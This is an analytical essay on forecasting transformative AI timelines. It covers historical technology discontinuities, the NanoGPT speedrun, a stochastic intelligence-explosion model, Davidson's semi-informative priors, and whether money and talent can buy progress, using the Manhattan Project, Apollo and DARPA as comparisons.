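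*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, gives Hanson a slight lead. But Hanson's view that progress comes from many small advances does not imply that it will be slow, because thousands of them can arrive very quickly if enough people or AI systems are looking for them. Hanson himself, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. Even Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is much earlier.

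In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues that innovation as a whole is smooth because it consists of many small, fairly independent lumps. But he makes a large exception for improvements in the process of innovating, which he says have been very lumpy. Transformative AI that could do scientists' work would surely be such an improvement. Hanson could still reply that large shifts can have gradual causes, with no single discovery determining when they happen. During the debate, for example, he guessed that farming began once people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place, and that industry began once the economy was large enough to make networks of specialists possible.

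### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out how often technology jumps. For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), they collected inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures on which it might show up, and gathered historical data. They then compared each new data point with the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, made in five years, so they would record a discontinuity of 95 years.

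The researchers counted a jump as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and as robust if it clearly broke with a well-defined trend. Across 38 trends, they found 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 events. Only ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Such jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average, so most progress came in other ways, even though the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

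Because of that selection, the counts are roughly upper bounds. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It estimates that about four of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and even that may be too many.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. The most dramatic is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on a newly discovered source of energy and required a critical mass. The bomb is probably the best precedent for a single discovery leading to a sudden, enormous advance, though turning that discovery into a weapon took a deliberate and expensive programme, the Manhattan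 Project.

Other jumps came from gradual progress that reached a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster and flying further for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern. A missile without power for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so Grace thinks that someone watching the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

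A jump on one measure may also mean very little. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for four decades. AI Impacts estimated that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one.

The *Great Eastern* later laid the second working telegraph cable across the Atlantic, another of the ten jumps. The first cable had failed in 1858 after about a month, and replacing it took eight years, mostly for lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts, put in much of his own money and kept raising more. Grace suggests that he may have brought fast communication across the ocean forward by years. If so, one person had considerable control over when an advance happened, even though it came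 in one large jump.

AI Impacts looked at two measures of AI and found no substantial jump in either chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, won a contest. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, although that trend was very short. AlexNet may have mattered more as a sign of where to put money and effort than as a leap in accuracy. Grace found some support for this pattern elsewhere. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump.

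### Eighty-two steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight specialised chips. Few historical records include the hours inventors worked, but this one comes close to doing so. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The combined speedup was about 33 times, equivalent to 82 successive gains of 4.4 percent each.

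METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the gains per record shrank after about record 19, in January 2025. By then the contestants had made training about 14 times as fast, an average gain of roughly 15 percent per record. Later records cut the remaining time by 57 percent, at roughly 1.3 percent per record, and no single contribution among them exceeded 8 percent.

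In that second period, each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of work, and this figure was stable over any long stretch. Individual records, however, involved a lot of luck. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their records had taken between 5 and 40 hours each, and that most of their time went into ideas that failed. One record needed about 20 hours of tinkering before there was any sign of success, while another took ten minutes. Contributors could not have scheduled their next idea, but their combined progress was still steady, much as the deliberate-process view predicts.

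METR's figure of 16 hours is rough. It comes from the two contributors' recollections and from an AI model's estimates of how long each change took, based on the submitted code. METR raised the model's estimates by 58 percent to match the contributors' recollections. METR puts the total at about 1,650 hours, which leaves out most of the earlier research that contestants borrowed.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how original their ideas were. Training became 31 times as fast overall. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a factor of about 21, and deep ones for only about 1.5. This seems to favour Hanson, but contestants had taken many of the most productive ideas from published papers and software. For example, record 12 gained 30 percent by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library. METR counts that as a shallow step because the switch was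 easy, although the library was sophisticated work. A series of small gains may therefore hide larger advances that somebody else has already funded.

The contest may also run at too small a scale to represent the leading laboratories. METR cites 2025 research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a few of these account for most of the progress at large scale, progress at the laboratories could be much lumpier than in the speedrun. And because contestants aim for a fixed standard, their records can only measure how much more efficiently a known ability can be reached. Byrnes could therefore accept all the results and still argue that no contestant was looking for the algorithm he has in mind.

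### When each idea speeds up the next

In the square-root calculation, the hundredth step takes as long on average as the first. If AI systems do the research, each advance may instead make the next one come sooner. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that both sides should put their assumptions about such returns into formal models, so that the assumptions could be tested against history. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which ideas arrive at random.

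In Li and colleagues' model, each new idea arrives after a random wait and multiplies capability by some factor. Higher capability then raises the arrival rate of the next idea, which equals a constant times capability to the power ε. The exponent ε is λ − β, where λ measures how strongly more research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With their example values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, ε is 0.39, so doubling capability raises the arrival rate by 31 percent.

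If λ is larger than β, the waits between ideas shrink so fast that infinitely many ideas arrive in a finite time, which is what an explosion means in this model. Nobody expects infinite progress in reality, and Chan and colleagues, whose working paper presents the version without randomness, treat that point as the place where the model breaks down. Li and colleagues proved that adding randomness doesn't change the threshold. Whatever the sizes of the ideas, an explosion is certain if λ exceeds β and impossible otherwise.

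Randomness turns the date of the explosion into a distribution, and the size of the ideas determines how wide it is. Li and colleagues calculated examples in which capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every four and a half months. Without randomness, the explosion would come after 16.7 months.

| Gain from each idea | Average time to explosion | 90 percent range | Chance within a year |
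|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost none |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| 100 percent (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| 900 percent (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

Li and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. The size of an idea is a free parameter that nobody has measured for AI research as a whole. If the average gain were 4.4 percent, as in the speedrun, the 90 percent range would be about five months wide, but applying a figure from a small contest to the whole field would be little more than a guess.

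In these examples, lumpier progress makes both an early and a late explosion more likely. The date stays uncertain even with infinitely many ideas, because the first few waits between ideas are the longest and make up much of the total time. If each idea doubles capability, the date is about as uncertain, relative to its average, as the total time for seven equal steps.

In this model, the range of likely dates narrows as the explosion approaches, but it doesn't shrink as a share of the time left. For ideas that double capability, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next idea, with a 90 percent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. When that wait has fallen to one month, the explosion is about four months away on average, but it could plausibly be as little as two months away or as much as seven.

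This affects anyone who plans to respond once the danger is clear. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time. It would have to start while the expected wait for the next doubling was at least 5.6 months. In the example, the wait is only 4.5 months at the start, so the government would already be too late.

Lumpy progress also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every idea arrive and has to decide, with a 5 percent chance of error, whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate. If each idea raises capability by 1 percent, the observer can decide after 6.6 months on average, when about ten months remain. If each idea doubles capability, the average rises to 17.3 months, and less than two months remain. Real observers would know less about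 the underlying rates, though they might have other evidence.

The results so far assume that the forecaster knows λ and β exactly. Li and colleagues also tried a rough range of values around the threshold, which gave a 74 percent chance of an explosion at some point. If one occurs, the median time in the version without randomness is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. Smaller ideas don't shorten this tail, because it comes from uncertainty about how strongly progress feeds on itself.

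The model leaves out much that could slow research, including shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that ideas arrive independently and never do harm. In a separate version, an improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay for deployment. Capability then never becomes infinite in a finite time, however short the delay, though it can still grow extraordinarily fast.

Developers could also delay the explosion by keeping some of their automated researchers off capabilities work. If they kept half off it throughout, the explosion in the version without randomness would come after about 44 months instead of 17. They could prevent the explosion altogether by moving a growing share of these researchers to other work. With the example values, capability would grow exponentially instead of exploding if that share reached 47 percent by the time capability had grown tenfold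 and 85 percent by the time it had grown a thousandfold.

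## What failure so far says about how close success is

Nobody knows the arrival rate of transformative AI, so a calculation that starts from a known rate has limited use. Researchers have tried to build thinking machines since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. That failure is evidence that the rate is low, because a long run of failures is more likely if the problem is hard. If the search were memoryless and its rate already known, seventy years of failure would leave next year's odds unchanged.

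### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the *N* days so far. His answer, the rule of succession, is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance was equally likely. This starting assumption has the same effect on the answer as having already seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

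In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson first applied this rule to AGI. The field of AI dates from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. After *n* failures, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of success within the next *m* trials. Counting each year as a trial, the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20 percent by the end of 2036. If six more years pass without AGI, the chance by the end of 2036 drops to about 12 percent.

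The rule looks much worse when applied from the start of AI research. Someone at Dartmouth who used it with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83 percent with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with one-month trials, although nothing about AI has changed. This happens because Laplace's rule gives the first trial an even chance of success, however short the trial is.

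After a long run of failures, the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast, which depends on the ratio of future trials to past failures. Switching from yearly to monthly trials multiplies both by twelve, so the probability of success by 2036 stays at about 20 percent. The ratio can change a great deal if a trial is defined as something other than a period of time.

### Davidson's four inputs

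Davidson kept Laplace's method but started from a more sensible guess. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. A "semi-informative prior" is what this person could reasonably believe, using common sense and the history of other technologies but no knowledge of how AI works.

The forecast needs four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that first guess. The start date and the definition of a trial together determine *n*, the number of failures so far. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then

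1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

Two forecasters may both start with a 1 in 100 chance of success per year, though one has records of many similar projects and the other is guessing. The first should revise the estimate less after failures, which means using more virtual successes. After 50 years of failure, a forecaster using ten virtual successes lowers the estimate only to 1 in 105, while one using 0.1 lowers it to 1 in 600. Davidson thought both reactions were unreasonable for AGI and preferred using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, which lowers the estimate to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 150.

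The first-trial probability affects the result most and is the hardest input to estimate. Davidson compared AGI with several groups of past and possible achievements. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had pursued successfully, with a median completion time of 75 years. Mathematicians had solved well-known conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Perhaps two past technological changes were as large as the one AGI would bring, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess.

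With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means an even chance of AGI within about 300 years of starting. The 64 failures up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which leaves about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The same failures would lower a starting chance of 1 in 10 to 1 in 74. Failure so far is therefore strong evidence that AGI is not easy, but weak evidence that it is far away. Davidson concluded that past failure does not justify putting the chance by 2036 much below 5 percent. A much lower estimate requires other evidence, or an expectation from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

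Failure so far is also only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster gives impossibility a 20 percent chance in 1956 and otherwise uses Davidson's best guess, 64 years of failure raise that chance only to 23 percent.

### Choosing a trial means choosing a view of progress

Davidson used three definitions of a trial: a calendar year of sustained research, a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and a 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run to date. Choosing among them amounts to choosing between the bleakest form of the random-arrival view and the deliberate-process view.

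If each calendar year counts as one trial, a field with a million researchers gets as many trials as a field with a hundred, and spending doesn't change the number unless it stops altogether. If a trial is instead a percentage increase in research or compute, spending determines how quickly trials happen, even though nobody can know which one will succeed.

Davidson derived the researcher-year definition from a standard economic model in which the yearly improvement in technology is proportional to the number of researchers times *A*^φ, where *A* is the level of technology. If φ is below 1, as the history of research suggests, *A* grows in proportion to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years raises *A* by about 2 percent. Davidson assumed that every 1 percent improvement in technology has the same unknown chance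 of producing AGI, so every 1 percent increase in total researcher-years also has a fixed chance of producing it.

To compare this with calendar years, he treated 4.3 percent as a typical yearly growth rate for research, based on American figures from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate gets the same forecast under either definition. AI research had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so it gets roughly two and a half times as many trials.

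The next table extends his method. It uses his best guess of 1 in 300, assumes that total research grew by 11 percent a year until 2020, and varies only what happens afterwards.

| Yearly growth in total research after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 if a trial is a calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036 if a trial is a 1 percent increase in research |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 percent | 4 percent | 3 percent |
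| 11 percent | 4 percent | 8 percent |
| 21 percent | 4 percent | 14 percent |

Compute gives a similar result. Under one of Davidson's methods, the chance by 2036 is 7 percent if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. For both figures, he counted one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute. He chose that ratio because OpenAI had found that better methods cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research had roughly doubled.

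With steady spending, the chance of success falls over time under both of these definitions, whereas it stays constant under the arrival-rate formula. It falls because the same yearly effort is a shrinking percentage of all the research done so far. When a field has been growing by 11 percent a year, one year's research is about a tenth of that total. If the yearly effort then stays constant, the total doubles in about ten years, and by then each year produces half as many trials as it did at the start.

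The compute definition also implies that if nobody ever trained a larger model than today's largest, there would be no more trials and so no chance of AGI. Few people would accept this literally, and Byrnes, who expects the missing algorithm to come from work on toy models, would reject it. Davidson described the definition as a way to explore one hypothesis.

Davidson pointed out that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier, cheaper ones have gone well. High spending is therefore partly a sign that AGI is near, as well as a possible cause of it, so someone who forced spending up without those early successes should expect a smaller effect than the forecasts suggest.

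Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent using calendar years, 8 percent using researcher-years and 15 percent using compute. The compute figure also relied on estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole evolution of nervous systems. He gave each definition an initial weight of 30 percent, left 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible values from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Equal weights are reasonable for a forecaster, but a funder needs to ask which definition is closest to the truth, because under the calendar-year definition spending doesn't affect the chance of success.

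### Whether a first trial means anything

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI published a guide to Davidson's method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the approach useless, objecting that AI research has no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability, let alone base the chances of all later trials on it. This is a fair criticism of the idea behind the formula, that research is a series of random trials. The work at Dartmouth in 1956 was not a random draw that might have produced AGI, and a year of research in 1957 could not have succeeded in the way that one in 2020 might have.

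Davidson replies in an appendix to the report that the trials need not be real. The four inputs produce a curve showing how likely AGI is to need any given amount of time, research or compute, and a forecaster can judge that curve directly. On this reading, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means an even chance of needing more than about 300 years, which is a clear claim even if people disagree with it.

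Davidson also tested what happens if AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes success in the first few years almost impossible. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25 percent and assumed nothing about how many achievements remained. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rises because the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moves to later decades. He expected other reasonable curves to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admitted his argument for this was not conclusive.

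This defence answers the charge of meaninglessness fairly well, but it gives much less support to the number itself. A forecaster who finds 100 years more natural than 300 gets about twice the probability by 2036, and the historical comparisons are too loose to decide between them.

### Difficulty across orders of magnitude

A second approach doesn't use trials. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a problem that people solve once they have spent a certain, unknown amount on it. His examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and machine superintelligence. By contrast, giving every child a laptop is hard, but people could estimate the cost quite well.

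In this model, spending fully controls the date of success, and luck plays no part. Nobody can predict the date, though, because nobody knows the threshold, just as the burglar doesn't know how many codes are left to try on the safe.

Cotton-Barratt argued that people who don't know a problem's difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten should spread their belief roughly evenly over orders of magnitude. A cost between $1 billion and $10 billion is then about as likely as one between $10 billion and $100 billion. Treating every dollar amount up to some limit as equally likely would be surprisingly confident, though it may seem more neutral. With a limit of $1 trillion, it would mean a 90 percent chance that solving the problem costs more than $100 billion.

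Let *x* be the lowest plausible cost and *y* the highest. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

This makes expected returns logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success. If the cost lies somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion, for instance, each doubling adds 10 percentage points. The first doubling takes another $1 billion and the last about $500 billion. Altman's rule for AI capability is also logarithmic, but it describes how models improve as resources grow. In Cotton-Barratt's model, nothing improves until the problem is suddenly solved, and the smooth curve describes only what people should expect beforehand.

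Failure changes the odds in opposite directions under the two approaches. In Davidson's formula, each failed trial makes the next one look less likely to succeed. With Cotton-Barratt's upper limit, the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 10 percent at $1 billion to 11 percent at $2 billion and 30 percent at $100 billion. Similarly, if lost keys are certainly in the house, each empty room makes the next room more likely to contain them, but if they may be somewhere else, each empty room also makes it more likely that they are not in the house at all. Davidson accepted that his method works badly for people who are confident of an upper limit. For those who think AGI will very probably arrive by the time a training run uses as much computation as evolution did, he recommended spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computation instead. That gave a 15 to 29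 percent chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending, which was higher than his other results.

Logarithmic returns may also apply to a whole field with many different problems, because researchers tend to solve the cheap ones first. In a later article, Cotton-Barratt noted that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States had stayed roughly level while spending on drug research grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though it may have other causes. He expected returns to be better than logarithmic early in a field's life and worse late in it. One study he cited compared the number of leading contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. With a square-root pattern, quadrupling the resources doubles the output, so extra money increases output much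 more in a young field.

### What an extra dollar is worth

If a problem will probably be solved eventually, an extra dollar today mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt used this idea to estimate what the dollar is worth. In a year when the field spends *R* dollars, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/*R* of a year. If the solution is worth *B* per year, the gain is *B*/*R*.

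He then assumed that funding grows at a steady rate, that other funders do not react to the extra dollar, and that difficulty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude up to *y*. Because spending grows exponentially, the field passes through equal shares of those orders of magnitude each year, and the yearly chance of success is constant. Adding up the expected gains over all future years gives approximately

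value per extra dollar = *B* × *p* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

Here *R* is current yearly spending, *z* is total spending so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time the total reaches *y*. The growth rate cancels out because faster growth brings the solution sooner but also makes one dollar a smaller part of the budget at that point.

Cotton-Barratt used nuclear fusion as an example. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that fusion has a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He took this as a sign that fusion might deserve more money and a more careful calculation.

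Most of the uncertainty about difficulty is inside a logarithm, which reduces its effect on the estimate. If fusion needed a thousandfold increase in total spending instead of a hundredfold, the benefit would fall only to about $14. If yearly spending were ten times higher, it would fall to about $2. How crowded a field is can therefore matter more than how hard its problem is. But this holds only if success is plausible at something near present levels of spending. Another few million dollars would not solve interstellar travel, and Cotton-Barratt added a correction factor for such cases. The formula also assumes that *B* is a benefit, because if the solution does harm, an extra dollar does harm by making it arrive sooner.

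### A hard problem or a bad approach

So far, people have learned from each failure only about the difficulty of the problem. But a laboratory that fails may have been trying the wrong approach. Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) gives the example of a computer scientist who wants an AI model to develop a new property, such as general intelligence, but doesn't know which design to use or how large the model must be.

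In Wu's model, a researcher can spend resources to think up a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. A valid approach succeeds at a random moment, sooner on average if the problem is easy. When an approach hasn't yet succeeded, the researcher can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan is to alternate between new approaches and old ones. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. After about one unit of time without success, the researcher's estimate of the probability that the first approach is valid has fallen to 41 percent, and the researcher switches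 to a second. When the second has failed for just as long, the estimate for the first has risen slightly, to 43 percent, even though the researcher has done no more work on it. This is because the second failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 60 to 69 percent, and failure is weaker evidence against an approach when the problem is hard. After this much work, a valid approach has a 35 percent chance of not having succeeded yet on a hard problem, but only a 12 percent chance on an easy one. The researcher then works on both approaches for a while before trying a third.

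Wu also found that persistence can be reasonable after many failures. If a group of approaches has failed for long enough, the best explanation is that all of them are flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about how hard the problem is. The researcher's estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards its starting value, and it becomes worth trying a new approach again. The researcher never stops trying new approaches if the hard version of the problem is solvable, but if that version is impossible, only a limited number are worth trying.

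Seventy years without AGI can therefore support different conclusions. Someone who thinks the field has had roughly the right approach for much of that time should count those years as evidence that AGI is hard. Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong approach, so for him their failure to become AGI is hardly evidence about how hard the missing algorithm is to find. Counting failed years can't show which view is right, because it treats every year as the same kind of attempt.

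### Priors and direct measurement

Davidson warned that a prior of this kind is not very useful when people can measure their progress and its speed, as engineers can with the number of transistors on a chip. He deliberately left out everything that AI systems could do. By 2026, forecasters have many such measurements, including pretraining loss and how quickly training is becoming more efficient. They disagree about what these imply for AGI, but most public arguments about timelines are now about the measurements and what they leave out, and seldom about the number of years since Dartmouth. Patel, for example, moved to a much earlier date largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

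Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. AGI did not arrive, but over the same years most forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Faster growth in spending than Davidson expected may explain some of that shift, but much of it must come from the evidence he chose to exclude.

Priors based on past failure are still useful to people who doubt that loss and test scores measure progress toward AGI. If AGI depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, improvements in those measurements may be very weak evidence of how close anyone is to finding it, and the amount of effort already put into the search is one of the few other pieces of evidence. But then only the work of people looking for that algorithm would count, and a trillion dollars of new data centres might add almost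 no trials.

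## When money and talent can buy progress

Levin and Maas argue that what research money can buy depends on how mature the theory is, and they use the atomic bomb as an example. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. James Chadwick had only just discovered the neutron, and nobody would know about nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so even a willing government would not have known what to fund. By 1942 physicists could list many of the main jobs, such as enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and give each to a different team. The Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three and a half years, and its spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP.

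In the simplest form of the arrival-rate formula, a problem's elasticity stays constant throughout the search. If Levin and Maas are right, it may start near zero and rise a great deal as researchers learn what the problem consists of.

### Surface area and the runway

A problem's "surface area" is how readily it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. Suppose a project would take ten years with its current staff, and 80 percent of the work can be divided this way, while the rest consists of steps that each depend on the one before. With ten times the staff, the divisible work takes 0.8 years instead of eight, and the whole project takes 2.8 years. If only 20 percent of the work can be divided, the same increase in staff only cuts the project to 8.2 years. No budget could bring the first project below two years or the second below eight.

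A field is on the runway once its surface area is large enough for a crash programme to reach the goal within several years. Levin and Maas have in mind a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. It would shorten a wait of a decade or more to something like the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, or at most the eight years Apollo took to reach the moon. A field can be on the runway even if most of the extra money is wasted, because cutting ten years to three and a half requires an elasticity of only about 0.46 if a funder spends ten times as much, and 0.23 if it spends a hundred times as much.

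Levin and Maas propose six signs that a runway is near. Researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to AGI if solved, and they know how performance depends on inputs. Progress relies more on equipment than on rare scientific insight. There are several possible ways around each obstacle, and experiments give quick results. Finally, people with inside knowledge start to act as if a runway is near.

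By late 2026 AI shows several of these signs. Developers have measured how performance responds to compute and data, and they spend heavily on equipment. Some experiments are very quick. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can now finish a training run in under two minutes. The field still lacks an agreed list of sub-problems. If Altman's rule holds, more resources would be enough and such a list would be almost unnecessary. But Sutskever says a company can only tell its researchers to go and come up with something, which would mean the problem has few distinct parts for them to work on.

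### Three scenarios for AGI

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field was most likely still approaching a runway. In this scenario, the AI systems of the time lacked some basic ingredient of human thought. Steady research over the following decades might supply it, and a crash programme would make sense only after that.

They also considered that AI might already have reached the stage where more money and talent would bring progress, and that few people had noticed. GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, had cost an estimated $12 million in compute to train. Perhaps it fell short of human ability only because it was too small, in which case a rich state could have overtaken OpenAI simply by outspending it.

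In the last scenario there is no runway, because only one idea is missing and applying it costs almost nothing. The surface area stays small until somebody finds the idea, and then AGI appears suddenly on existing machines. Byrnes expects something close to this. A funder could still pay more people to look for the idea, but it might come from mathematics or neuroscience, and the funder would hardly know whom to pay.

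Levin and Maas would find this surprising, because the projects they consider most comparable, including Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, were all completed through large-scale engineering. I think a sceptic could fairly reply that these are famous as megaprojects, and a list of megaprojects will never include an invention made cheaply. A fairer list might include the World Wide Web. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed it with virtually no financial support. He could do so because other people had already paid to build the internet.

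### What 0.4 percent of GDP bought

Spending on Apollo peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for the US Congress, Stine (2009) put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars and that of Apollo at $98 billion. Stine compared them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. That research cost $118 billion over 35 years, and most observers consider it less successful. Between 1975 and 1980 it received about $7 billion a year, as much as Apollo's yearly average and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion.

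Something other than yearly budgets must therefore explain the difference in results. Stine emphasises goals and customers. Anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had landed on the moon, and the government was the only customer, so the price hardly mattered. Energy researchers were supposed to make supplies more diverse, commercially viable and cleaner, aims that sometimes conflicted. Their inventions also had to compete with oil, which had become much cheaper by 1986. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had set up to support large projects that industry would not fund, closed that year.

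Critics make a similar complaint about the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. Dan Turner-Evans thinks its 26 challenges are far too many for a moonshot, and the Good Science Project endorses his argument in *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*.

Transformative AI is somewhere between Apollo and energy research. Engineers can aim at a definite pretraining loss, but they don't know what loss would be low enough. Like energy technology, AI has to attract paying customers, but it has done so much more easily.

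The Manhattan Project also shows how a large budget can help deal with uncertainty. Its managers did not know which fuel they could produce effectively, so they paid for uranium enrichment in Tennessee and plutonium production in Washington State at the same time. If they had tried one first and it had failed, they might have lost years. This speed was expensive, and the cost was hard to foresee. According to Stine, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times as much.

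### DARPA's premature sprint

The US government tried to buy machine intelligence through the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993 at an extra cost of $1 billion, or about $100 million a year. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a plan with many features of a runway sprint. DARPA's managers treated intelligent machines as a single problem with connected parts. They expected better chip manufacturing to lead to better chips, then faster computers, then AI software, and finally machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person.

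The initiative got its hardware but not its software. The plan relied on expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write down after questioning human specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second, while DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 per second. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, explains that faster computers could not make such systems intelligent. One early medical program with only 475 rules had taken 20 person-years to write, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything a person knows. The initiative's self-driving vehicle also had trouble, because shadows, patches of asphalt or the low autumn sun could make it lose the edge of the road.

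Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. Its plan was detailed and each part sounded reasonable, but one essential part depended on a method that would never work well enough. A convincing list of sub-problems is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because people can divide the wrong approach into parts as neatly as the right one.

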